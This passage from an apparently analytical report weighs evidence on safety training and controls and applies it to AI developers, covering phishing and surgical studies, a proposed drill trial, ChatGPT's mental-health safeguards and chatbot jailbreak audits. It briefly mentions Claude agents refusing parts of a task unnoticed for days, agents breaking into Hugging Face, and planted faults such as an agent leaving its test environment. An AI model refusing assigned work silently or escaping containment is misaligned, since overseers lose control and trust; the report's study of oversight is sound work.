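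Burke (2011) replied with a follow-up study and found that hands-on training had a clear advantage when the hazard was severe and almost none when it was mild. He suggests that dread makes people pay attention when they practise for something that could kill them. His explanation is plausible, although he was defending his own earlier result.

If he is right, a short video is enough to teach employees to adjust their chairs, and a developer should save its simulations for dangerous events. It is less clear whether dread would help staff at an AI developer, because an on-call engineer sees a line in a log and may not picture the harm as easily as a chemical worker pictures an explosion.

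### Phishing training at a hospital system

AI developers have to stop outsiders from stealing their model weights, and attackers often get into companies through deceptive emails. Many employers therefore send fake phishing emails to their own staff and show a training page to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this approach at UC San Diego Health, where 19,789 employees each received one fake email a month for eight months.

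The hospital system randomly divided its staff into five groups. Four groups saw different kinds of training after clicking, from a simple page of advice to an interactive exercise about the email that had fooled them. The control group saw an error message.

The average click rate on the emails was 1.7 percentage points lower among trained employees. After adjusting for differences such as which email people received, Ho and colleagues estimated that training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5%. The study included so many employees that this result is unlikely to be due to chance, but the benefit is small.

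The choice of phishing email affected click rates far more than the training did. About 2% of recipients clicked on a request to reset their Outlook password, and about 31% clicked on news about the vacation policy. Training hardly helped against the vacation email, with click rates of 31.0% in the control group and 29.9% to 32.0% in the trained groups. Over the eight months, 56% of all employees clicked at least once.

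A small drop in clicks can give almost no protection against an attacker who needs only one. If a phishing email reaches 100 employees and training lowers each person's chance of clicking from 11.7% to 10%, the chance that at least one clicks remains above 99.99%.

Part of the problem was that only people who clicked saw the training, so in a typical exercise about 90% of employees received none. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them.

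People who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later phishing email than people who received one and did not finish. This could be a selection effect, because conscientious people may be more likely both to finish the exercise and to avoid clicking. Ho and colleagues doubt that selection explains the whole difference, since people who finished the simple advice page did no better than those who closed it. But the interactive exercises took more effort and fewer people finished them, so those who did may have been unusually careful. Even if the exercise caused the whole reduction and every employee completed it, about 27% of them would still fall for the vacation email.

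The hospital system also required a yearly computer security course. Ho and colleagues found no significant link between how recently people had taken it and how often they clicked. This is weaker evidence than the trial because everyone had to take the course, so the comparison could not detect a lasting benefit from taking it the first time. But an employer that requires the course every year presumably believes that the benefit fades, and the data do not support that belief.

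Phishing training has also had poor results in other large studies. Ho and colleagues describe a 15-month experiment with 14,000 employees of another organisation, in which trained people clicked more often than untrained ones. In a later study by some of the same researchers, the training was as effective as an email that only warned people about the consequences of failing again.

The San Diego experiment did not measure whether training made people report suspicious emails faster. Fast reporting could be the more useful skill, because one quick report lets the security team delete the email from everyone else's inbox. Training will not stop every employee from being fooled, but it might work if it gets one in twenty to report the email.

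### Training the whole operating room

The best-known evidence that training can save lives comes from American veterans' hospitals. In *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (2010), Neily, Mills and colleagues studied 182,409 operations at 108 of these hospitals.

The programme took much more effort than a phishing page. Each hospital prepared for two months, then closed its operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians could train together. They practised methods from aviation, such as challenging a colleague who is about to make a dangerous mistake. Afterwards, teams had to use checklists to hold briefings before and after operations. Coaches interviewed each hospital about its progress four times over the following year.

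Yearly deaths within 30 days of surgery fell from 17 to 14 per 1,000 operations in the 74 hospitals that took part in the training, and from 15 to 14 in the 34 that had not yet started. After adjusting for the patients' risks, Neily and colleagues estimated declines of 18% in the participating hospitals and 7% in the others. Each additional quarter in the programme was associated with about 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations, or 2 fewer over a year.

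There are several reasons to doubt that the programme caused the whole difference:

- The hospitals did not join in random order. Regional directors ranked the available dates by how ready their hospitals were, and a hospital that is ready for training may be improving anyway.
- The trained hospitals started with more deaths, and both groups ended at 14 per 1,000. Hospitals with an unusually bad year tend to move back towards the average even if nobody intervenes.
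- The hospitals introduced checklists as part of the programme, so the study cannot separate the effect of the training from theirs.

Catharine Paddock of Medical News Today adds that the hospitals with the greatest need may have trained first, and that veterans may differ from other patients. The first concern is less serious because the organisers did not have the mortality data when they set the order of training, although local directors may have had a good idea of how their hospitals were doing.

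Chance may also explain part of the gap. Dividing the two results gives a 12% larger drop in the trained hospitals, but if the two estimates are independent, their margins of error allow anything from a 25% larger drop to a 4% smaller one. Neily and colleagues made a better comparison by matching hospitals with similar starting points, and they found a statistically significant difference. Matching can only account for what they measured, however, and they did not measure how motivated a hospital's managers were.

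Young-Xu, Neily and Mills (2011) found in *Association between implementation of a medical team training program and surgical morbidity* that complications fell too. This makes the drop in deaths less likely to be a fluke, but the evidence comes from the same programme, which rolled out training in a non-random order. The training probably helped, but its effect could be well below the headline figure.

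### What the stronger programmes did differently

The surgical teams practised by talking through real operations in their own operating rooms, with the colleagues who would be there the next morning. A hospital clerk who read a page of advice on phishing had to remember it weeks later, while busy with something else. Burke's results also favour practice over reading advice, at least for severe hazards.

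Training whole teams also prepares staff to respond to each other, which individual courses can't do. A nurse who learns to question a surgeon will soon stop if the surgeon hasn't learned to listen. At an AI developer, the person who sees the alert, the person who understands the test and the person who can shut it down may work in three different teams. At OpenAI, what one team saw in May had not reached the leaders who handled the July alert.

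The veterans' programme taught staff to speak up about safety risks, but speaking up only protects a patient if the team then pauses. An AI developer could give any on-call engineer the authority to stop any test run without asking a manager, and promise not to punish honest false alarms. No study above isolates the effect of such a rule, but staff who know about a danger gain little from learning more if they lack permission to act on it.

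A randomised trial offers some evidence that repeating training helps. German nursing schools gave some students seven sessions over three years on protecting their skin, and gave others a single information sheet. The sessions improved skin health by 0.60 standard deviations more than the sheet did, the largest difference in any health outcome that Robson and colleagues found between two kinds of training. The sessions were also more interactive, so repetition may not explain the whole difference.

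Security training may need repeating because its gains can fade. Ho and colleagues cite research in which security quiz scores returned to their old level after four or five months, and one study in which the gains disappeared after a month. A yearly course would leave these employees untrained for most of the year. But repeating a bad course does not make it effective. In San Diego, each additional advice page people completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking on a later email, probably in part because only people who kept clicking could complete several.

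These features tend to occur together, in organisations that take training seriously, so nobody knows how much each of them contributes.

### Changing the equipment first

Safety engineers often prefer not to rely on training. They use a *hierarchy of controls*, which ranks ways of dealing with a hazard by how little they depend on people behaving perfectly. Removing the hazard ranks first, followed by replacing it with something less dangerous and isolating people from it. Training comes next, together with rules and warning signs, and protective equipment comes last.

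For a test of how well an AI model can attack computer systems, the ranking might look like this:

| Control | Example |
|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Run the test on machines with no physical connection to the internet |
| Replace it | Test a weaker model where that answers the question |
| Isolate it | Cut off a run automatically when an agent contacts an unapproved address |
| Change how people work | Train on-call staff to stop a suspicious run |
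| Protect those exposed | Help possible targets strengthen their own systems |

Physically disconnecting a model from the internet during tests is more reliable than depending on staff to respond to alerts, because it works every time without anyone having to make the right decision at four in the morning or after twenty false alarms. But some tests require internet access, so a developer that removes the connection may learn less about what its model can do.

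Phishing is a good example of the hierarchy. Ho and colleagues suggest that organisations with limited money should invest in technical protection rather than training. Some password managers fill in a password only on the correct website, so they don't enter it when an employee clicks on a fake link. Hardware security keys make a stolen password much less useful. These tools don't stop every kind of phishing, and some people find them awkward, but they still work when an employee makes a mistake.

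The box-cutter trial had a third group of supermarkets, whose workers received new safety cutters along with the instruction. Robson and colleagues left this group out of their review of training because comparing it with untrained workers would have mixed the effect of the instruction with that of the cutters. An employer that buys safer tools and holds a course in the same month may likewise credit the course with benefits that came from the tools.

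Staff still need training when a developer has safety equipment, because people have to install the controls and they make mistakes, as Anthropic did with its cyber tests and its feedback platforms. Developers should also automate the check that controls work. For example, a platform could send itself a dangerous test request every hour and shut down if the classifier fails to block it. Staff would then need training mainly for failures that have no automated response, which are also the hardest to practise.

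### What AI developers disclose

Developers publish more about how staff can report problems than about which problems they train staff to notice. In August 2025, Anthropic described three channels for its employees: an emergency system for potentially harmful uses of its products, a forum for general concerns, and an anonymous channel for possible violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy. It says confidentiality protections let employees raise concerns without fear of retaliation.

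Separate reporting channels are sensible because an emergency and a suspicion about a manager need different treatment. To judge whether the channels work, outsiders would need to know how many reports arrive, how quickly someone responds and how many reports lead to a change. If the anonymous channel receives no reports, that could mean there is nothing to report or that nobody trusts it.

The description covers employees, but many of the people who could notice a fault are contractors. If a red-teamer on Anthropic's unscreened feedback platforms had learned that dangerous requests should normally fail, they might have wondered why theirs were succeeding, but they would also have needed to know whom to tell.

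OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a formal plan for responding to AI safety incidents. Employees, automated monitors, users, regulators and the press can all escalate a possible incident. The plan sets out how to judge its severity and which teams to notify. Response teams investigate the cause and contain the damage, and OpenAI may hold a review afterwards "if needed". The framework also says that OpenAI promotes "security awareness across the organization", but that phrase doesn't make clear whether staff practise with realistic exercises or only see posters.

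OpenAI published this description of its incident response plan a month before the alert of 27 June. The plan may be good and may have helped with other incidents, but it did not lead to the right decision that day. The description includes neither drills nor a target time for stopping a dangerous run. OpenAI could easily add both without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

Outside evaluators need preparation too. Anthropic now asks its evaluators to check every environment before they start, but a written request, like a lecture, only tells them what to do. A better check would be to give them an environment with a deliberate leak and see whether they find it before the test begins.

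Regulation adds little pressure to do any of this. The staff survey suggested in the EU's Code of Practice measures knowledge at most. The AI Act, in the version the EU adopted in 2024, also required companies that provide or use AI systems to work towards sufficient "AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate the systems for them, which can include contractors. But literacy is also a form of knowledge, and the trials above show that gains in knowledge may do little to reduce injuries.

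Neither Anthropic's description of its reporting channels nor OpenAI's description of incident response includes an estimate of how many incidents training has prevented. A developer may well have such figures internally, but without them outsiders have to guess from the effects of training in hospitals and supermarkets.

### A trial that a developer could run

A large developer could find out within a year whether drills improve its response to incidents. It would randomly assign half of the teams that run or monitor its models to monthly drills, and measure how well every team handles realistic faults that outsiders plant in the developer's systems.

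It should assign whole teams, including the contractors and outside testers who work with them, because colleagues talk to each other and share shifts. In a drill, the team would get an ambiguous alert, work out what was happening and stop a practice run, using the same tools and permissions as in a real emergency. The other teams would get the written incident plan and a monthly reminder. They need the reminder because a simple warning worked as well as training in one of the phishing studies, and the developer needs to know whether drills add anything to it.

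Independent evaluators would then plant faults without warning, for example:

- a classifier that someone has switched off on one internal platform;
- an agent that leaves its test environment and contacts a dummy server;
- a monitor that has stopped sending alerts.

The analysts would record whether the team detected the fault within a day, and how long passed between the first visible sign and the run or platform stopping. A fault that nobody noticed should count as the full 24 hours. If such cases were left out, a team that caught only the obvious faults would appear very fast.

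The evaluators should also send some harmless alerts. Otherwise a team could get a perfect score by stopping the run at every alert. Doing that in real work would be expensive, and managers would soon take away the team's permission to stop runs.

Suppose that teams without drills detect 40% of the planted faults, and the developer wants an 80% chance of noticing an improvement to 60%. If all the results were independent, each half of the trial would need about

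7.84 × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 94 faults.

Results from the same team aren't independent, since some teams are better than others. With eight faults per team and a correlation of 0.1 between those results, the number of faults in each half of the trial has to grow by a factor of 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7, to about 160. That requires 20 teams in each half, or 40 in total. A developer with fewer teams could share the trial with a competitor, which would also test whether the drills work in more than one company.

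The drills would take little staff time. If 20 teams of six people drill for two hours a month over eight months, they will use 1,920 staff hours, about one employee's working year. Planting the faults safely would take additional work, because the evaluators would need dummy targets and someone who knows about each test and can end it immediately.

The most serious risk of the trial is that staff might begin to assume every alarm is a test. The developer should therefore require the same response to every alarm and reveal only afterwards which ones were planted. It should also include some kinds of faults that the drills never covered, because a team that improves only on rehearsed faults has learned to recognise the examples, and a real failure will probably look different.

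The developer could test the hierarchy of controls in the same trial by giving half of the teams in each group software that pauses a run after a serious alert until a person approves resuming it. The trial would need no more teams to estimate the average effect of the drills and of the software, but 40 teams would be too few to tell reliably whether the two work better together.

The trial would measure behaviour rather than harm because real break-ins are too rare to use as an outcome, as the earlier arithmetic on before-and-after comparisons showed. But the time needed to stop a run is closely tied to the damage it can do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had from 11 to 13 July to work, and stopping them in the first hour would have left them much less time to steal anything.

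Before the trial starts, the developer should publish the outcome measures and commit to releasing the results whatever they are. If the drills cut the time to stop a run from hours to minutes, every team should get them. If the automatic pause works as well without the drills, the developer should install the pause everywhere and spend the training hours on the faults the software misses.

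## Everyday harm to people who use AI products

Break-ins by AI agents are too rare to count in a trial, but people in distress talk to chatbots every minute of the day. Developers keep logs of these conversations and can try a new safeguard on some users first, so the people who work on problems like this one should be the best placed in the AI industry to show that safety work reduces harm. OpenAI has the means to run such a trial. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced in September 2025 that the company had begun testing a system that passes individual sensitive messages to a more careful model (quoted in Willison, 2025).

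### What OpenAI reported

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5, to respond better to people in distress. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped with the update, for instance by writing ideal answers and rating the model's answers. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the results for three kinds of conversation.

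| | Suicide and self-harm | Psychosis or mania | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users in a given week | 0.15% | 0.07% | 0.15% |
| Fall in undesired answers, real conversations | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Fall in undesired answers, rated by clinicians | 52% | 39% | 42% |
| Answers that passed an automated test, before and after | 77%, 91% | 27%, 92% | 50%, 97% |

The falls in real conversations are OpenAI's own estimates. The company searched ChatGPT's traffic for signs of distress and compared the answers with its written guides to good and bad behaviour. The baseline was the 15 August version of GPT-5.

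The clinicians rated more than 1,800 answers to difficult conversations, comparing the new model with GPT-4o, an older one. Their ratings are probably the best evidence of the three, although OpenAI recruited the clinicians and the same network also helped write the ideal answers. The clinicians agreed with each other on whether an answer was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

The automated tests probably exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that AI models graded the answers and that OpenAI built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly. Tests built from one model's failures make almost any replacement look more improved than it is. Forbidden answers fell by 90% and 95% on the addendum's two new tests, for mental health and emotional reliance, compared with 47% and 44% on two self-harm tests that OpenAI already had when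 it launched the August version.

### A test that found the opposite

Two weeks before OpenAI published these results, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, reported that GPT-5 was more dangerous than GPT-4o. According to Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*, CCDH researchers sent each model the same 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and drug abuse. GPT-5 gave harmful content in 63 answers (53%) and GPT-4o in 52 (43%). GPT-5 also encouraged the user to continue in 99% of its answers, compared with 9% for GPT-4o.

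The difference in harmful content could be chance. If we treat the answers as independent, two equally safe models would differ by this much about 15% of the time. Comparing the models prompt by prompt might give a clearer result. The difference in follow-up offers is far too large to be chance, but whether an offer is harmful depends on what the model offers, which could be help finding a doctor.

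Both organisations could be right, for three reasons:

- They probably tested different versions. CCDH published on 14 October, only 11 days after the update, so its GPT-5 was most likely the one OpenAI was replacing.
- They looked at different conversations. CCDH mostly asked for dangerous information, including about dieting and drugs. OpenAI looked for people who seemed suicidal, delusional or too attached to the chatbot.
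- They may have counted failures differently. GPT-5 introduced a method that OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes as making answers as helpful as possible within safety limits, where older models would simply refuse. CCDH complained that GPT-5 often printed a warning right next to the harmful material. A grader who looks for a caring tone and a helpline number might pass an answer that CCDH would fail.

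OpenAI's own figures give some support to CCDH's finding that the August version was worse than GPT-4o. OpenAI reported that the October model gave 52% fewer undesired answers about suicide and self-harm than GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians, and 65% fewer than the August version. If GPT-4o gave 100 such answers, the October model would give 48 and the August version about 137 (48/0.35). That would make the August version 37% worse than GPT-4o, while CCDH found it 21% worse. This is only a rough check, because the 52% and the 65% come from different conversations and different judges. But it suggests that part of the improvement OpenAI announced in October reversed a decline that came with its August launch.

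Around the time of CCDH's report, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues and would "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". His reason was that the restrictions made ChatGPT less useful to many people who had no such problems. In relaxing them, OpenAI was taking more risk because it trusted a safeguard, so a fall in bad answers before the change doesn't guarantee a fall afterwards.

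### From a percentage to conversations per week

More than 800 million people used ChatGPT each week in October 2025, according to eMarketer's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*. If 0.15% of them showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, that is 1.2 million people every week.

The number of bad conversations a 65% fall prevented also depends on how often conversations went badly before. OpenAI did not publish that rate for real conversations. The table shows three guesses, assuming one conversation per person.

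| Conversations with an undesired answer, before | Number per week before | Number per week after | Prevented per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12,000 | 4,200 | 7,800 |
| 5% | 60,000 | 21,000 | 39,000 |
| 20% | 240,000 | 84,000 | 156,000 |

The same 65% reduction could therefore mean 7,800 or 156,000 fewer bad conversations a week. Growth in use offsets some of this reduction. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, which would raise every number in the "after" column by an eighth.

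Long conversations reduce the benefit further, because OpenAI measured the fall per answer. Suppose someone receives 20 answers and each has a 10% chance of being bad. The chance of at least one bad answer is 88%. Cutting the rate per answer by 65% lowers this to 51%, a fall of only 42%. (This assumes that the answers are independent. In reality, a model that has gone wrong once may be more likely to do so again.)

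The 1.2 million figure is also uncertain. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to find enough of the real cases. If it wrongly flagged 0.05% of all users, 400,000 of the 1.2 million would be false alarms. The count also leaves out some real cases.

None of these numbers measures how many people were harmed. An answer falls short if it doesn't "fully comply" with OpenAI's guides, so leaving out a helpline number and helping with a suicide plan could both count. Most people who get a poor answer probably come to no harm, though some people are harmed even after a good answer.

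### Newer models and outside tests

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a May update that helps ChatGPT detect danger that builds up gradually, partly by keeping short notes on earlier conversations. OpenAI reports that safe responses "improved by 50%" in simulated long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% in a test across several conversations.

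These percentages are hard to interpret without a starting rate. If safe responses rose from 40% to 60%, failures fell by a third. If they rose from 60% to 90%, failures fell by three quarters. Either way, a rate that grew by 50% can't have started above 67%. Seven months earlier, OpenAI reported that its models were more than 95% reliable in another set of difficult long conversations. A high score on one set evidently doesn't carry over to the next, so there is good reason to be careful with OpenAI's newest figure. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises an October 2026 report in the *Wall Street Journal*, gives that figure as about 99% safe responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model.

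CCDH seems to have moved on from self-harm to violence. In May, Kaun (2026) presented the group's old self-harm results alongside a new study in which eight of ten chatbots helped plan an attack. She showed no repeat of the self-harm test on a newer model.

Outside researchers have found improvement, though none repeated either side's test. According to Digital Trends, a study from City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, which has since become one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce delusions or encourage dependence. ChatGPT has probably become safer for people in crisis since 2025, but nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed how much safer it is in real use.

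AI products may have improved mainly on the problems that developers measure. Common Sense Media (2025), a non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI with Stanford researchers. In November 2025, it reported that the chatbots had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide but still consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions common among young people.

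Protection also differs greatly between products. In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) ran 420 multi-message attacks on four companies' chatbots, covering six kinds of harm listed in a Canadian bill. They tested the public apps and, where they could, the interfaces other companies use to build on the same models.

| Company | Attacks that succeeded through the developer interface | Attacks that succeeded in the public app |
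|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 62% | 38% |
| Google | 62% | 67% |
| Anthropic | 2% (Claude Haiku) | Low |
| Meta | Not tested | 5% |

OpenAI's app may be safer than its developer interface because the app has additional safeguards. The researchers couldn't confirm this because the app mostly ran a smaller model than the one they tested through the interface. If the safeguards explain the gap, people who use ChatGPT's models through another company's app don't get that protection.

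These rates are for persistent attackers and don't measure how often an ordinary user gets a dangerous answer. But the gaps between companies show that much better protection is technically possible.

### Parental controls for teenagers

In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025), OpenAI promised parental controls "within the next month". It introduced them on time, before the end of September.

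In the first outside check, in October 2025, Common Sense Media (2025) found that ChatGPT's guardrails had improved but still rated the product "High Risk" and advised teenagers not to use it for mental health advice.

OpenAI went further in August 2026 with ChatGPT for Teens. Android Authority's *OpenAI built a version of ChatGPT* (2026) describes stronger default protections, an option for parents to block use during set hours, and limited safety alerts. The mode switches on automatically when OpenAI knows or estimates that a user is under 18. This should greatly increase coverage, because Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* warns that most families don't understand or adopt parental controls. But the alerts still work only if a parent links an account to the teenager's.

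In October 2026 Common Sense Media rated the new ChatGPT for Teens mode an unacceptable risk. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the mode failed in five key areas. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, ChatGPT often alerted parents late or not at all when test accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and did not reliably suggest a helpline.

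OpenAI disputes the test, saying that linking accounts and activating alerts can take hours, so the testers may have finished too early. Common Sense Media replies that some accounts had been linked for long enough and that none produced a timely alert. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* describes weeks of testing, which makes OpenAI's explanation less likely, though an individual account could still have been new. The two sides could settle this by publishing when each account was linked, when the worrying message arrived and when any alert went out.

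On the same day, OpenAI reported that in nearly half of the teenagers' conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared, the user took a break or left within five minutes. But many conversations end within five minutes anyway. OpenAI could measure the reminder's effect by hiding it from a random tenth of users and comparing how many leave.

### Why lawsuits don't measure harm

Families allege that chatbots led their relatives to suicide or supported them in it. By October 2026, people had filed at least 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends. It notes that reported links between chatbot use and deaths don't establish the cause. In the best-known case, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, allege that his conversations with ChatGPT contributed to his death. OpenAI (2025) replies that the complaint quoted his chats selectively,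 and gave the court the transcripts under seal. States have also sued, though California's suit against OpenAI concerns its agents rather than users in distress.

Even if every allegation is true, the number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how often chatbots injure people. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide at 29. Months later, a friend looked through her laptop, and her parents learned that she had confided in ChatGPT. They chose not to sue. Other families may never look through the person's chats, or may not find a lawyer.

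Lawsuits also lag behind the harm they allege. Families can still sue over GPT-4o, which OpenAI has retired, so the number of lawsuits could rise while newer models become safer. It could also rise because publicity about one case prompts others, or fall because a settlement discourages them. Lawsuits can still change what companies do. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion and limit teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram, settling claims that it had designed the platforms to addict children.

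### What developers would have to publish

To show that fewer conversations go wrong, a developer would have to publish the number of risky conversations and the share of those that got a bad answer, before and after each change. It should count minor faults separately from dangerous help. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones because its methods change. OpenAI could solve this by also applying each new method to a stored sample of old conversations.

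Counts of what a company did are less useful. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI referred more than 200 cases to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, without a breakdown. Like OpenAI's counts of disrupted misuse, this figure means little without an estimate of how many cases OpenAI missed. Complaints could help find the missed cases, but only if someone reads them. CCDH used an account posing as a 13-year-old in Dublin to report harmful answers, and OpenAI did not respond to 19 of the 20 reports, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*.

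To show that fewer people are injured, a developer has to find out what happens to users after their conversations. It could ask users for permission to let independent researchers link their chats to hospital records, then introduce the next safeguard to a random half of those who agree. Nobody knows before the trial whether the safeguard is better, so the other half wouldn't be denied a protection already known to be better.

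Suppose 24,000 at-risk people, 2% of those OpenAI flags in a week, agree to join a trial, and 1 in 200 would normally need hospital treatment for self-harm within three months. (The 2% and the 1 in 200 are invented.) The half without the new safeguard would have about 60 such cases, enough to detect a safeguard that halves them. Detecting a 10% reduction would take about 1,490 cases in that half, and so about 300,000 people in each half. Only a company with hundreds of millions of users could run that trial, and half of the people it flags in a week would have to join.

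## How AI developers differ from the employers that have been studied

AI developers differ in several ways, including scale, from the factories, hospitals and chemical companies behind most of the evidence on safety programmes. Few employers have as many people to study as OpenAI does. Some of these differences should make safety programmes less effective at AI developers, and others more effective.

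High-containment biology laboratories are probably the workplaces with hazards most similar to those at AI developers. Their staff study dangerous pathogens behind airlocks, in rooms where air pressure and filters keep the pathogens from escaping. In the strictest laboratories, called BSL-4, they handle viruses such as Ebola. An accident can harm people who have no connection to the laboratory.

| Workplace | Who is harmed | How often accidents occur | Who sets standards | Who can stop work |
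|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | Mostly workers | Often enough for yearly statistics | Government; ISO 45001 is voluntary | Managers; in the US, a court if the regulator asks |
| Hospital | Mostly patients | Complications in about 4% of operations in the Ontario study | Governments and professional bodies | The surgical team |
| Nuclear plant | Workers and neighbours | Serious ones very rarely | Government regulator, with industry reviewers | Operators and the regulator |
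| High-containment laboratory | Staff first, then possibly the public | Unknown, because reporting is patchy | National authorities; ISO 35001 is mostly voluntary | The laboratory; the licensing authority where one exists |
| AI developer | Mostly users and other outsiders | Bad answers daily; several break-ins by agents in 2026; no catastrophe | Mostly the developer, within new laws | Mostly the developer; the EU can restrict a model's sale |

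Developers have unusual control over the last two columns. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top management approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision.

Governments have more power over some laboratories than over AI developers. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) reports that Canada and the Philippines renew laboratory licences every year and Australia every three years, while England and Germany grant them permanently. In 2014 the White House imposed a moratorium on certain experiments with influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, according to *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017). California's SB 53 does not require AI developers to hold a licence.

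### What laboratories know about their accidents

Garbuglia and colleagues cite a worldwide study that found 309 laboratory infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021, eight of them fatal. Staff made procedural errors in 69.3% of these incidents. The true number of incidents is probably higher, because laboratories often have no duty to report them. Manheim and Lewis (2022) found in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* that no earlier list of such events was complete, partly because the lists relied on people reporting their own accidents.

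The number of incidents is also a poor measure of harm. In 2019 Brucella bacteria spread through the air in Lanzhou, China, and infected staff at a veterinary research institute and people in the surrounding community. Garbuglia and colleagues link the outbreak to the use of expired disinfectant. By the end of November 2020, the city's health commission had reported 10,528 cases from this one outbreak.

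Ritterson and Casagrande of Gryphon Scientific, which assessed the risks of dangerous virus research for the US government, concluded that human error was the largest part of the risk. In their model, a person was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to the alarm for a failed exhaust fan than the fan was to fail. OpenAI's staff made this kind of error on 27 June, when they responded wrongly even though monitoring had worked. The figure of 30 is a rough estimate, because the firm found only one source that had measured human error in biological laboratories and took most of its error rates from aerospace and nuclear power.

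There is even less evidence on biosafety training. *Biosafety and biosecurity capacity building*, an account of a Kenyan programme in its tenth year, reports that the programme has trained 115 laboratory staff, but this figure doesn't measure whether the training reduced risk. The programme also holds monthly meetings where staff discuss accidents and changes to procedures. These meetings may be more useful than the initial course, but we can't determine that from the number of people trained.

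*Measuring training effectiveness of laboratory biosafety program* evaluates a course for laboratories in 22 countries and claims to be one of the few biosafety studies to show effects on behaviour and results. The results it describes are better safety practices in participants' laboratories rather than fewer infections. On whether training improves health, it cites a review that is evidently the inconclusive one by Robson and colleagues.

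More knowledge might not have prevented many of the accidents. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine infections, mostly in highly educated people with years of experience with pathogens. These cases show that expertise is not enough to prevent infection, but not that experts are at greater risk than beginners, since experts may do more of the work.

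Garbuglia and colleagues blame many infections on insufficient training and recommend ISO 35001, a standard for managing biological risks that requires continuous training. They do not compare accident rates at certified and uncertified laboratories. AI developers can therefore learn a good deal from laboratories about how accidents begin, but not how many accidents a course or a certificate would prevent.

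### The people at risk and the people in training

An engineer at an AI developer who leaves out a filter endangers strangers, whereas a factory worker who removes a machine guard endangers himself. Anthropic had 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), while OpenAI's ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users. Studies of OHSAS 18001 certificates measured injuries to employees, so they provide little evidence about the people a developer is most likely to harm. Training also tends to work less well when it aims to protect outsiders, so it is less likely to succeed at a developer. Hospitals are a better guide than factories because their staff can also harm others, though surgeons, unlike AI engineers, can see the people they might harm.

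Much of the work at an AI developer is no longer done by people who could attend a training course. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing states that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Infobae notes that Anthropic doesn't define a "contribution" and that nobody outside the company has verified several of its internal figures. The figure also promotes Claude, which Anthropic sells. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports a lower share for a more demanding kind of work, also by Anthropic's own measure.

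People still direct and review this work, but they have less time for each piece. Code contributed per engineer has grown more than 45-fold since 2024. If an engineer still reviews a colleague's code for an hour a day, the amount that got an hour in 2024 now gets less than 80 seconds. By June, human review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

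AI agents also now do some of the monitoring. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that they succeed without help in 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, compared with 25% of tasks that involve writing code for the systems that serve its models. Training on-call staff is less useful if an agent detects a warning first and doesn't pass it on.

The modest benefits of staff training should shrink further at a developer, unless the training concentrates on the decisions that people still make instead of AI agents. In principle, a developer can train its agents too, and the training would apply to every copy of a model without having to be repeated. But supervisors don't always know what the agents are doing. Webull reports a case from Anthropic in which Claude agents refused parts of a task and nobody noticed until a manual review three days later.

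### Rules that may be unproven or out of date

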